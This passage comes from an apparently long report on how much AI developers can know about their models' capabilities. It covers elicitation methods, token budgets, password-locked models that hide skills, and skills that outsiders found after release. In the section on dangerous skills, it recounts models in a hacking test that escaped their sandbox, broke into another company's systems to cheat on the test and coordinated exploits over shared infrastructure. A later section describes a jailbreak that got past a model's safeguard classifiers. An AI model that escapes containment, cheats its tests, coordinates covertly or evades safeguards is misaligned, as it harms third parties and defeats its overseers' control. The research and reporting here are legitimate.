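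Most of the improvement therefore came from work that a developer normally does before release, and skilled outsiders could add only a little. This is some evidence that a developer who tests its finished model competently won't be far wrong about what the model can do. But METR expected that much more improvement was possible. It could fine-tune the model only through OpenAI's restricted service, and few of its tasks concerned dangerous skills. Two popular open-source scaffolds also did noticeably worse than METR's basic one with the same model, so a developer that uses a scaffold can still elicit capabilities poorly.

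Neither study could show how much skill remained hidden, because nobody knew the models' true limits. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) solved this problem by hiding known skills on purpose. They trained models to perform well only if the prompt contained a password, and otherwise to imitate a much weaker model. They then tried to recover the hidden skills without the password.

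Fine-tuning on a single good example was often enough to recover most of the hidden performance on tasks with long answers, such as writing code, although multiple-choice questions took a few hundred. Training on one kind of problem could also unlock others, even some the researchers had locked with a different password. When the researchers could recognise a good answer but had only poor examples, reward-based training still recovered most of the performance, provided the examples weren't too poor.

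This suggests that a developer can find many hidden skills with little effort if it knows which skill to look for and can show the model what success looks like. But if the model is better at the task than any available expert, the developer may not be able to show it what success looks like. Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* points out that a model's best strategy may also be one that no human would demonstrate. On one set of AI research tasks, AI agents checked their scores about eight times as often as human experts did. Fine-tuning alone also doesn't reveal what a model could do with new tools or a better scaffold, which is what Marlow failed to discover.

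### Computation budgets

The most striking recent results come from letting models work for longer. Models read and write text in short pieces called tokens, and testers usually limit how many a model may use on each task. METR's limit in 2024 was 500,000 tokens, and its agents had stopped improving by the time they reached it.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, which describes work with the security company Irregular, reports that small token limits stopped being enough for hacking tests around November 2025. The newest models could make good use of token budgets ten to fifty times larger than usual. When AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt, the models solved about 8% of the tasks only after using more than 10 million.

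Each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might succeed 30% of the time with 50 million. That increase is about 4.6 doublings, so each one would add a little over five points.

An attempt under the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average and always less than $60. In Marlow's case, the outside researchers gave the model twenty attempts at each of fifty tasks, a thousand in all. At AISI's average price, Marlow could have run the same test for about $10,000, plus the wages of the people who set it up.

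AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the gap using the 80% time horizon, which is the length of task, judged by how long a skilled person would need, at which a model succeeds 80% of the time. On hacking tasks, the best models' horizon rose from roughly two hours with 2.5 million tokens per task to roughly fourteen hours with 50 million. The fourteen-hour figure is probably an extrapolation, since the longest task in AISI's tests takes twelve hours, according to ITPro's *AI is getting better at security*.

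AISI had used the 2.5-million-token limit for its regular estimates and acknowledged that this understated what the best models could do. It kept the limit partly to keep results comparable over time. A capped test can be reasonable for tracking progress, but it is a poor basis for calling a model safe. In one simulated attack, which would take an expert about twenty hours, no model reached the end with a budget below 30 million tokens, so a tester who stopped at 10 million would have concluded that none of them could do it.

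*How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) examined whether other subjects show the same pattern. The researchers gave six models from Anthropic and OpenAI the same simple scaffold and ran each task ten times. In half of the runs, they told the model whether its answers were correct. The models could keep submitting new answers until they ran out of tokens or began repeating themselves. The table compares the usual token limits with the larger ones in the study.

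| Test | Usual limit per attempt | Limit in the study | Average gain in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| TerminalBench (tasks at a command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
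| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The two large gains varied widely between models, and the FrontierMath result rests on only twelve problems. The gains in software engineering were small partly because testers already use generous limits there. On HealthBench, even a budget hundreds of times larger made almost no difference. AISI suggests that extra computation helps most when a model can check its own work, for example by running a program or testing an attack. A small test budget is therefore especially misleading for hacking. On a separate set of short hacking tasks that McFadyen and colleagues analysed, all ten models were still improving at 50 million tokens.

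Allowing more submissions also raised scores, by between 6 and 17 points over a model's first answer across the five tests. On Humanity's Last Exam the gain was 25 points if the model learned whether each answer was right, but only 9 if it did not. McFadyen and colleagues counted a task as solved if any of the answers was correct, so a user who can't tell which answer is correct would benefit less than these figures suggest. A criminal trying to break into a network, however, can easily tell whether an attempt worked.

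Newer models usually gain more from a large budget than older ones do, because they can use it to solve harder tasks. A developer that keeps the same test from one model to the next may therefore miss more each time. Even if Marlow had carefully followed a routine that worked for last year's model, it couldn't assume the routine was still good enough.

How people work with a model can matter as much as the computation. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) describes two trials in which doctors diagnosed written cases with GPT-4. In the first, doctors with access to the model scored only two points higher than doctors without it, although GPT-4 alone beat the unaided doctors by sixteen. In the second, the doctor and the model assessed each case independently, and the model then combined their assessments. Accuracy rose to between 82% and 85%, compared with 75% for doctors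 using conventional resources. Anyone who saw only the first trial would have concluded that the model was of little use to doctors.

### What post-training can reach

A developer can't try every method, but it can compare its model with what other teams have achieved using similar resources. In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) collected scores for about 5,000 models and tested more than 2,000 others. For each amount of pretraining computation, they estimated the score that only the top 2% of models exceed after post-training, and treated it as the practical limit of post-training.

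The limit for models with 10^24 arithmetic operations of initial training was 54% on a set of hard mathematics problems. If a developer used that much computation and its model solves 35% of the problems, other teams' results suggest that better post-training could add about nineteen points. The developer could treat that gap as a warning that its elicitation was weak, even without knowing which method would close it.

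Models with only their initial training were already near the limit on knowledge tests, but well below it on mathematics and following instructions. Breaking into a network takes many steps of reasoning, so it may be more like mathematics than recalling facts. If so, a low score from a model with little post-training is an especially poor measure of how well it could hack.

The limits were fairly stable over time. When Zhang and colleagues estimated them from one period's models and checked them against the next period's, the share of new models below the limit stayed within two percentage points of the expected 98% on four of the six tests. In mathematics, however, the limit kept rising. The limit also describes only models that people have built and tested, which is a weakness for safety purposes because a new kind of post-training could raise it for everyone. In addition, none of the six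 tests measures a dangerous skill.

### Why a test score is a lower bound

A developer that tries several methods can report the best score among them. The best score from all feasible methods can't be lower than that, because they include the ones the developer tried. If T is the set of methods it tried, F is the set of all feasible methods and s(m) is the score from method m, then

max s(m) over T ≤ max s(m) over F.

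Further testing can show that a model is capable of more than earlier tests found, but it can never show that the model is capable of nothing further, since someone may still find a better method. Marlow tried a single method, with which the model completed four tasks out of fifty. The outside researchers raised that to thirty-one, which is also only a lower bound on what the model can do.

The way a model's score changes during a test gives some idea of how much ability the test missed. AISI explains that a score still rising when the test stops can't be the model's ceiling. A score that has levelled off is more reassuring, but only about the method used. McFadyen and colleagues note that a score can level off before the model reaches the limit of its ability, either because of a time limit or because the model handles its notes badly.

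The argument assumes that the score is genuine. If the test's answers were in the model's training data, the score may be higher than the model's real ability. Even a genuine score is a lower bound only for the test itself. Real systems may be harder to break into than practice ones, so succeeding at 31 of 50 practice break-ins doesn't mean that the model could break into 62% of hospitals. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which tests before release don't reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk, and often make it look more useful than it is in practice. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) adds that showing a system can complete a task is little evidence of how reliably it will succeed.

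A model may also perform differently when it recognises that it is being tested.

### When a test team can stand in for likely misusers

A test score that is only a lower bound on what a model can do may still be an upper bound on what certain people will do with it. If a developer's testers are better at drawing out the model's capabilities than anyone likely to misuse it, and they can't get it to do something dangerous, the misusers probably can't either. The testers therefore don't need to find the best possible method. Redwood Research, a group that studies AI safety, calls this human-bounding elicitation.

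In Redwood Research's example, a hundred full-time contractors stand in for terrorists who act alone. The contractors probably outnumber all such terrorists and are probably more skilled. A developer can judge whether the substitution works by comparing the two groups' labour and skill, and an outsider can check the comparison. The developer also has to give its testers as much computation and time as a misuser could get. AISI therefore recommends considering what skills, expertise and computing resources each type of malicious user has. A test with a small budget shows what an amateur might manage, but it shows much less about a foreign intelligence service.

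Refusals can hide a model's skill, so testers can use a version that the developer has trained only to be helpful, as Redwood Research discusses. This version might still hold back on some dangerous tasks unless its training included similar tasks.

A hundred contractors can't match everyone who studies AI. Thousands of researchers and hobbyists will keep inventing scaffolds and training methods for as long as people use the model, and a criminal can use any method they publish. Redwood Research accepts that a developer probably can't create a test team equal to "the entirety of the ML research community". The criminal in Marlow's case was no more skilled than Marlow's staff, but by the time of the attack he could follow the outside researchers' method.

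Redwood Research proposes repeating the tests whenever methods improve. The contractors can read the same publications as the terrorists, so retesting lets them keep their advantage. Each round's results hold only until conditions change. Marlow could have tried the new scaffold on the day the researchers published it, seen the higher score and restricted access before the crime.

This works only while the developer controls the model, so it fails if the developer publishes the weights or someone steals them. Before publishing weights, a developer would have to guess how much methods will improve over the model's life. If it keeps the model on its own computers, it only has to keep up with methods people have already invented. A single test before release is therefore a weak basis for confidence in either case, but a developer that keeps control of the model can correct its mistake.

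### How companies test and document in practice

Tests before release usually consist of prompts that testers chose because they are difficult, serious or hostile, according to *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026). The paper proposes also running the new model on a representative sample of real conversations to estimate how often it will misbehave in normal use. This is useful for a fault that appears once in ten thousand ordinary chats, but it probably would not have helped Marlow, because such a sample is unlikely to include anyone who has built a scaffold for attacking hospitals.

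Companies also use red teams, groups of testers who act as attackers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a red team's results can depend heavily on its members, their instructions, the number of rounds of attacks they make and whether the model has tools. A red team that finds nothing hasn't shown that the risk is low, particularly if it had little time or limited access.

Published results have sometimes been far too low. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with a single attempt per task. When it recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it got about 0.72. Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 on part of a set of research tasks, although METR had already got 0.51 from the older Sonnet 3.6. On one group of hacking tests, other researchers raised Meta's result from 5% to 100% with better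 elicitation. Meta seems to have been right that the model was not dangerous, but its test was not good evidence for that conclusion.

These examples date from 2025 or earlier, and people remember them because the errors were large, so they don't show how well companies usually test. Developers often publish too little about their methods for outsiders to judge this. In March 2026, AISI noted that some organisations had begun to report the limits they place on tokens, turns, time and cost, but that the practice was inconsistent. Without that information, a reader can't tell whether a model failed because it lacked the skill or because it reached one of those limits.

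*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the commitments in twelve AI developers' published safety policies against 65 criteria based on risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest, with 34%, and the median was 18%. A company that adopted the best of the twelve developers' commitments on each criterion would have scored 54%.

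Most of the companies scored close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. Their policies focused on familiar risks, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. This matters for a presumption of knowledge because a developer can't elicit a skill it never thinks to look for. But Stelling and colleagues scored written commitments rather than practice, and their standard is demanding for such a young industry. A company may test for more than it promises to, or carry out its promises poorly.

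Some developers have responded sensibly to the limits of their tests. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities*, a research agenda that drew on a meeting of more than a hundred participants, reports that several can no longer rule out a high risk that their models could help someone misuse biology. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because they couldn't rule out that the models would help novices make weapons. They didn't know whether their models could do this, but they took precautions as if the models could. Marlow, by contrast, treated its lack of evidence as a reason to call the risk low.

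### Three parts of the elicitation gap

The elicitation gap includes capabilities that a developer could have found with little effort, some that it could have found only with great effort, and some that nobody then knew how to find. No study described here divides a single model's gap this way, so the relative sizes of these three groups are unknown. Still, the evidence gives a reasonable idea of what belongs in each.

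Developers can close part of the gap with known methods at modest cost. They can give a model clear prompts, standard tools, a memory for notes, repeated attempts and tens of millions of tokens, and fine-tune it on a few good examples of each skill that worries them. All twenty-seven of the break-ins that Marlow missed fall into this part of the gap, since the researchers used familiar techniques and the test would have cost around $10,000 in computation. This part can be large for hacking, but extra tokens would have revealed almost nothing about a model's ability to answer medical questions.

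Even with known methods, further gains soon become expensive if success rises by the same amount with each doubling of the budget. Five more doublings from 50 million tokens would raise the limit to 1.6 billion per attempt. If cost rose in proportion, each attempt would cost about $320, and Marlow's thousand attempts would cost $320,000. At the rate of gain in AISI's example, the five doublings might add about twenty-seven percentage points to the success rate. A large company could afford this for hacking, but would find it much harder to do for every skill that might be dangerous. AISI estimates that a task that would take a person a week can require billions of tokens.

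Long programmes of specialised training also belong in this group, but what counts as expensive changes quickly. As computation gets cheaper, an attack that was too costly for a criminal on release day may become affordable a year later, even with the same model and method. A court deciding what a reasonable developer would have spent should use the prices at release, but it could also ask whether the developer tested again as prices fell.

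Developers cannot test a model before release with methods that nobody has invented yet. Researchers described chain-of-thought prompting, in which a model writes out its reasoning step by step, in 2022. Davidson and colleagues estimate that it gives a gain of more than nine on many tests, with no further training. A developer that released a large model in 2020 could have used the method at almost no cost, but nobody knew about it. A bigger testing budget would have helped only if the developer had happened to invent it.

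Nobody can measure before release how much future methods will add to a model's skill. Zhang and colleagues found stable limits on four of their six tests but a rising limit in mathematics, which suggests that new methods sometimes add little and sometimes a lot. In 2024, Eli and Joel tried to predict these gains in *Forecasting future gains due to post training enhancements*, but they said their work contained "a lot of" guesswork. Davidson and colleagues instead suggest a safety buffer, which means adding protections while a model's measured skill is still below the dangerous level. The right size for the buffer depends on how much methods will improve, which the developer still has to guess.

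## Capabilities found by users and researchers after release

Cases much like Marlow's have occurred with real models. In seven well-documented ones since 2022, people outside the company discovered a skill for themselves by using a released model, and each discovery involved more than getting past a safeguard. Most of the skills are harmless, but the way people found them shows how hard a developer would have had to look to find them.

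### Arithmetic, chess and photographs

OpenAI released text-davinci-002, a version of GPT-3, in early 2022. A few months later, *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (Kojima et al., 2022) reported that adding the words "Let's think step by step" before each answer raised the model's accuracy from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on another set, GSM8K. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts.

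Much of the gain did not depend on the exact wording. *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* (2022) compared several phrases on the same model and found that "Let's think" alone raised the MultiArith score to 57.5%, about two-thirds of Kojima's gain. This makes the case hard to classify. Nobody had published the phrase when OpenAI released the model, so OpenAI could have argued that the method did not yet exist. An injured person could have replied that adding two words to a prompt required no new research.

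Slatton (2023) had tried to build a chess program on GPT-4 by describing the board and asking the model to reason step by step, but the program lost badly to a very weak opponent. On 18 September 2023, Slatton reported that OpenAI's new gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct could play at about 1800 Elo, the rating of a strong club player. It beat the chess program Stockfish set to a 1700 rating, lost respectably at 2000, and never attempted an illegal move. Carlini confirmed the skill by connecting the model to a chess site with a short program.

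Slatton concluded that only the models trained to chat were bad at chess, because the new model just continues a piece of text. GPT-4 is a different model, so this doesn't prove that it could have played well. But *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* had already argued that ChatGPT, which was notorious for illegal moves, played at around 1000 Elo with the right prompt. Its author later added a note that this estimate was too low.

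The third case is weaker. OpenAI released o3 on 16 April 2025, and users were soon asking it where photographs had been taken. On 28 April the programmer Simon Willison (2025) described a contest between o3 and Sam Patterson, a master-level player of GeoGuessr, a game about locating photographs. The model won narrowly over five rounds. Its guess was better in only two rounds, but those two guesses were accurate enough to decide the match. When Patterson added false coordinates to a picture, the model detected that they pointed to a suburb of Bangkok while the scene looked Andean.

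A stranger could use this skill to work out where somebody lives. However, OpenAI had partly disclosed it, since an example in the company's own announcement seems to have started the craze, according to the Brazilian site Manual do Usuário. Much of the skill may also have been present in the older GPT-4o, as TechCrunch found that o3 was not much better.

### Open problems in mathematics

In 2025, mathematicians who had dismissed AI models as too error-prone began experimenting with them. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that they were surprised the models could help with new research as well as puzzles. Three discoveries from early 2026 are unusually well documented.

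*Claude's Cycles* (Knuth, 2026) describes a problem that Knuth had been working on for several weeks. A three-dimensional grid has m points along each side, and three one-way links leave every point. The task is to divide all the links into three round trips that each visit every point exactly once. At the end of February, Knuth's friend Filip Stappers gave the problem, in Knuth's wording, to Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier. He told the model to record its progress after every program it ran.

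Claude produced a method for odd values of m after thirty-one rounds of exploration over about an hour. Stappers checked it for every odd value from 3 to 101, and Knuth wrote the proof. Stappers had to restart the model after errors and keep reminding it to take notes. Claude got stuck on even values. In early March another friend of Knuth's used GPT-5.3-Codex to find a method for even values from 8 upwards, and then used GPT-5.4 Pro to prove that it worked.

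GPT-5.4 Pro is the closest real counterpart to Marlow's model. OpenAI released it on 5 March 2026, after giving early access to the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* reports that the model solved 38% of the hardest tier of problems with known answers, but none of a separate set of open research problems. After the release, Kevin Barreto, a mathematics undergraduate, and Liam Price, who has no advanced training in the subject, got the model to solve one of these open problems. The problem is to find the largest possible hypergraphs (networks whose links can join more than two points) without a certain property.

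Will Brian, the mathematician who contributed the problem, confirmed the answer. Epoch AI's *A Ramsey-style Problem on Hypergraphs* quotes him as saying he had earlier wondered whether the model's approach might be possible. Epoch AI's *First AI solution on FrontierMath* reports that Epoch reproduced the result in its own scaffold, where the standard GPT-5.4, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 could all solve the problem at least some of the time. Customers had been using Opus 4.6 since early February, so at least one model on the market had this ability a month before OpenAI released GPT-5.4. A competent independent test had recorded a score of zero for this skill before two enthusiasts elicited it.

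In mid-April, about six weeks after the release, Price pasted another open problem into GPT-5.4 Pro, this one from a website of conjectures by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Scientific American's *An amateur just solved a 60-year-old math problem—by asking AI* reports that he used a single prompt and did not know the problem's history. The model took about 80 minutes to find a proof and another 30 to write it up, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.4 Pro reportedly solves a longstanding open Erdős math problem*.

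The problem concerns primitive sets, sets of whole numbers in which no number divides another. A set's score is the sum of 1/(a log a) over every number a in it. Erdős and two colleagues conjectured that the highest possible score approaches 1 as the smallest number in the set grows. The best previous upper bound was about 1.399. *Primitive sets and von Mangoldt chains* (Alexeev, Barreto and colleagues, 2026) develops the model's idea and proves the conjecture.

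Their method starts from a randomly chosen number n and divides it by one of its prime-power factors, choosing each power of a prime p with probability log p/log n. It repeats this step on the result until it reaches 1. Every number in this chain divides the ones before it, so the chain can include at most one member of a primitive set. The chances of hitting each member therefore add up to at most 1. With the right starting probabilities, the chance of hitting a is close to 1/(a log a), so the set's score can't be much more than 1.

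The formula behind these probabilities was well known in related areas. Terence Tao, who co-wrote the paper, told Scientific American that people who had worked on the problem all made a "slight wrong turn at move one". The model's raw proof was poorly written, and experts had to work out what it meant. The proof's main idea has since helped to prove several other results, and a similar unaided run of the model settled a second Erdős conjecture.

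OpenAI had publicly described the model's mathematical ability only through test scores. *Introducing GPT-5.4* lists the 38% from the hardest tier but doesn't mention open problems, and the *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026), the safety report for the standard version, has no section on mathematics. Whether OpenAI "knew" of the skill therefore depends on how specific the knowledge must be, which was also the dispute in the Monsanto case. OpenAI knew that the model was exceptionally strong at mathematics, but nothing it published shows that it expected an amateur to settle a sixty-year-old conjecture with one prompt.

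### Recognising an anonymous author

In the same week as Price's discovery, the journalist Kelsey Piper made one about privacy. She privately tests each new model by pasting in some of her unpublished writing and asking who wrote it. Claude Opus 4.7, which Anthropic had just released, was the first to pass. SFist's *Writer Discovers Claude Opus Can Identify Her From 125 Words* (2026) dates her post announcing the result to 17 April 2026.

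In *I can never talk to an AI anonymously again*, Piper (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 identified her from 125 words of a draft about a television series. ChatGPT and Google's Gemini guessed other writers. Opus 4.7 also recognised her from a school progress report, a film review, about 500 words of a fantasy novel and a college application essay she had written fifteen years earlier. Piper had turned off the model's memory, and she got the same answer on a friend's computer and through the interface that programmers use. The previous version, Opus 4.6, had named someone else as the author of the film review.

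Stevens (2026), in *Claude knows who you are*, repeated Piper's experiment a day later and found that the model reliably recognised a much less famous writer. So the model can't have been naming Piper only because it had learned that she likes to play this guessing game, as one reader suggested. It failed to identify Piper's friends who publish little under their own names, although it sometimes named other people in their social circle. Neither writer measured a success rate over a large sample.

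Of the four discoveries from 2026, only this one has an obvious victim. An employer could paste an anonymous complaint into a model and ask which employee wrote it. Piper expects this to work within a year or two even for people who have published much less than she has.

### What it would have taken to find them first

| Skill | Model and release | Discovery | What would have found it |
|---|---|---|---|
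| Arithmetic with step-by-step reasoning | text-davinci-002, early 2022 | May 2022 | No published method, though a trivial change to the prompt was enough |
| Chess | gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, September 2023 | 18 September 2023 | Ordinary testing |
| Locating photographs | o3, 16 April 2025 | Within days | Ordinary testing |
| Knuth's grid problem | Claude Opus 4.6, early February 2026 | About 27 February 2026 | Ordinary methods and an hour's coaching, on the right problem |
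| Hypergraph problem | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | After release | More persistent testing than Epoch AI's first attempt |
| Erdős's conjecture on primitive sets | GPT-5.4 Pro, 5 March 2026 | Mid-April 2026 | One ordinary prompt, but exceptional effort to find the right problem |
| Recognising authors | Claude Opus 4.7, April 2026 | 17 April 2026 | Ordinary testing |

Only the first of these discoveries needed a method invented after the release. Most of the others came from prompts that any of the developer's employees could have typed. The hard part was thinking of what to ask, whereas Marlow knew what to test for but tested it badly.

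A developer could try to solve this by testing for everything, and the cost is easy to estimate in mathematics. Adamczewski and Bloom (2026), in *FrontierMath Erdős*, counted 652 of Erdős's problems on the website that were still open in August 2026, and allowed models $300 for each problem they tested. One attempt at every open problem would therefore cost up to about $196,000. OpenAI could easily afford this, though experts would have to read hundreds of supposed proofs unless a computer could check them. Developers can't test for every harmful skill in the same way, because nobody can list them all.

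A presumption of knowledge is therefore easier to defend for skills that a careful developer would test for. Identifying anonymous authors is probably one of them, since the danger is easy to understand and a test takes minutes. A careful developer would not think to test whether a model can solve a particular open problem in number theory, and that ability is unlikely to lead to a lawsuit.

The public record doesn't establish what the developers privately knew, but there is a hint in the chess case. According to a December 2023 OpenAI paper quoted by Willison (2024), GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those between players rated 1800 or higher. Someone at OpenAI evidently chose that threshold, so the company probably expected its models to learn some chess. But the paper is about GPT-4 and doesn't show whether anyone tested gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct before release.

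The two cases involving Claude reveal even less about what the developer knew, because neither Knuth nor Piper discusses what Anthropic had tested. Its staff may have known about both skills or been as surprised as Knuth was. Only internal test logs and messages could show which is true.

### Dangerous skills that developers found themselves

OpenAI also found a dangerous skill in GPT-5.4 before its customers did. On the day of release, the company announced that it was treating the model as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, a category in its policy on dangerous capabilities. The system card describes tests on hacking puzzles, known software flaws and simulated networks, as well as assessments by outsiders. OpenAI released the model with monitoring, limits on who could use it for sensitive work, and blocks on some high-risk requests.

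OpenAI disclosed the model's hacking skill before release, but amateurs discovered what the same generation of model could do in mathematics. The most likely reason is that OpenAI's policy called for tests in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement, but not mathematics. The skills it tested for got their own sections in the system card. Encouragingly, this suggests that developers can find many of the skills they most fear. If someone later used GPT-5.4 to attack a hospital, the claimant would not need a presumption to show that OpenAI had known the model was good at hacking.

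CSIS's *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners* (2026) recounts how, during OpenAI's internal testing in July 2026, models taking a hacking test escaped their isolated environment through a previously unknown vulnerability. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, and took information that helped them cheat on the test. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. It had discovered the capability through its own testing rather than from a customer, but only after its models had used it against a real company.

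According to a timeline that CSIS cites, OpenAI had a warning weeks earlier, when models in training used shared infrastructure to coordinate exploits. The company noticed only when this caused an outage. It fixed the immediate flaws and resumed training, but within days the models had rebuilt their channel of communication. If the timeline is right, OpenAI had actual knowledge of at least part of the danger. The incident also complicates any rule that requires more thorough testing, because testing for hacking skill can itself cause harm if the developer doesn't contain it properly.

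### Which discoveries become known

Seven cases can't show how often developers miss a skill, because people mostly report successes. Tao calls this one of the biggest biases in judging AI tools. Someone who tries a model on an open problem and fails has little reason to announce it, and a report of failure would get less attention than a success. Price had been giving models Erdős problems for months, and nobody has published how many of his attempts failed.

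Some successes also look more impressive than they are. In The Decoder's *Terence Tao says GPT-5.2 Pro cracked an Erdős problem*, Tao cautions that Erdős problems vary in difficulty by several orders of magnitude. Scientific American adds that many AI solutions were less original than they first appeared. The proof about primitive sets is a better example than most because specialists had tried and failed to solve the problem.

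A fixed list of tasks avoids the reporting problem, since the testers publish the failures too. Adamczewski and Bloom gave five AI systems the same 68 open Erdős problems and the same budget, and GPT-6 Astra solved two of them (3%). That figure has the opposite bias, because Bloom had picked the problems for their interest and difficulty from those still unsolved in August 2026, which excluded any that AI had already solved.

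Controlled trials can do the same for dangerous skills. In one study that CSIS describes, people without expertise had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible plan for recovering a virus if they used an advanced model and the internet rather than the internet alone. If one in ten would have succeeded with the internet alone, about one in three would with the model. But in a laboratory trial with 153 participants and models from mid-2025, researchers found no significant effect on whether people could complete several stages of the work. The first study alone would have made the models look more dangerous than the two studies together suggest.

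The seven cases also leave out skills that developers predicted correctly. If a developer announces that its model is good at spreadsheets and customers agree, nobody writes an article about it. To estimate fairly how often developers are wrong, we would need a list of their predictions before release and a check of each one afterwards, and no such record exists for any of these models.

The sample also leaves out discoveries that people keep to themselves. A criminal who finds a useful capability in a model has a strong reason not to publish it. Piper kept her test secret until a model passed, so developers could not have learned about it from her before then.

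The short delays in these cases, from a day or so to about six weeks in the 2026 cases with clear dates, may also be misleading, because enthusiasts try new models when they appear and then move on. When OpenAI released GPT-5.4, it planned to withdraw GPT-5.2 Thinking from ChatGPT three months later. If a skill takes a year to find, people may never find it in a model that its developer has retired, but someone could still find it in a model whose weights anyone can download.

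## Knowing that jailbreaks exist and knowing a particular one

OpenAI knew before release that GPT-5.4 was good at hacking and added safeguards for that reason. A developer in that position can be fairly sure that somebody will get past the safeguards, but it often learns which prompt works, and what the prompt unlocks, only when an outsider finds it.

A court that presumed a developer "knew of the jailbreak" could therefore mean that the developer knew people would find some jailbreak (knowledge of a class), or that it knew a particular prompt gets a particular kind of harmful help from a particular model (knowledge of an instance). A lock maker knows that burglars can pick locks, but it may not know that a bent hairpin opens its newest lock.

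Developers often admit that jailbreaks exist. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* that every safeguard in the industry is vulnerable to limited jailbreaks. It added that someone will probably find a universal jailbreak, which unlocks a wide range of harmful behaviour, and that it had said so when it released the model. A claimant could quote these words to show that Anthropic had this general knowledge, and would not need a presumption. A presumption that Anthropic knew of a particular jailbreak would help the claimant a great deal, but perhaps nobody knew of that jailbreak.

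The Supreme Court of Canada made a similar distinction for buyers in *ABB v. Domtar*. Domtar knew of a general debate about boiler tubes, but the court did not treat this as knowledge that its own welds were defective. A court would need a further reason to treat general awareness as knowledge when the party is a seller. The usual reason is that a manufacturer could have found out more, but whether a developer could have found a particular jailbreak depends on how hard it was to find.

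### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

This difference was one issue in a June 2026 dispute between Anthropic and the US government. On 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of the same underlying model. It gave Claude Mythos 5, which is better at finding and exploiting software vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, to a few trusted partners for defensive work. It released Claude Fable 5 to the public with much stronger safeguards.

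Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes classifiers, smaller AI systems that watch each conversation and block dangerous requests, as an especially important part of these safeguards. Anthropic deliberately set them to block many requests that were probably harmless, leaving a "safety margin" around the harmful ones. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Claude Fable 5 is out for public use*, the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, and testers had not found a universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours.

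By 11 June, researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way past the safeguards. They got Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reports that Amazon called administration officials that night, and that at least five other companies contacted senior officials that evening or the next morning.

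Accounts of the next day conflict. An official told Axios that the administration had spoken to Anthropic for hours early on Friday 12 June, trying to get it to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic said that the government called at 1 p.m. and gave the company ninety minutes to take both models down, giving no details beyond a "national security threat". The Commerce Department's order, which arrived at 5.21 p.m., barred all foreign nationals from using either model, even if they lived in the United States or worked for Anthropic. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models worldwide that night.

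The government did not publish the order. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* concludes that the order's most likely basis was the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which allows the Commerce Department to tell a company privately, by letter, that it needs an export licence. The department had often sent such letters to companies that sell chips to China, but never one this broad.

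A senior official blamed Anthropic's "recklessness" in responding to the problem, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, said that the government warned Anthropic and that the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the flaw or withdraw the model, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken*. A source close to Anthropic told Fox Business that the company had received no details and had never refused to fix anything.

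Anthropic replied that the jailbreak had not exposed any of the skills that made Mythos 5 unusual. It tested less capable models and found that many of them, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tried, even the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same demonstration code.

Katie Moussouris, the head of Luta Security, read Amazon's report at Anthropic's invitation. She told Axios that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report, because the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask. CyberScoop's *US lifting export control restrictions on Anthropic’s Mythos, Fable* also describes the capabilities in the report as far short of cutting-edge. It quotes Christopher Padilla, who ran export administration under George W. Bush, on "the risks of ad hoc, transactional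 policymaking".

Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports a wider range of opinion. Dean Ball, who had served briefly in the Trump administration, called the order "cartoonish". Peter Girnus, a cybersecurity researcher, thought Anthropic had brought the order on itself by describing its product in its publicity as a weapon.

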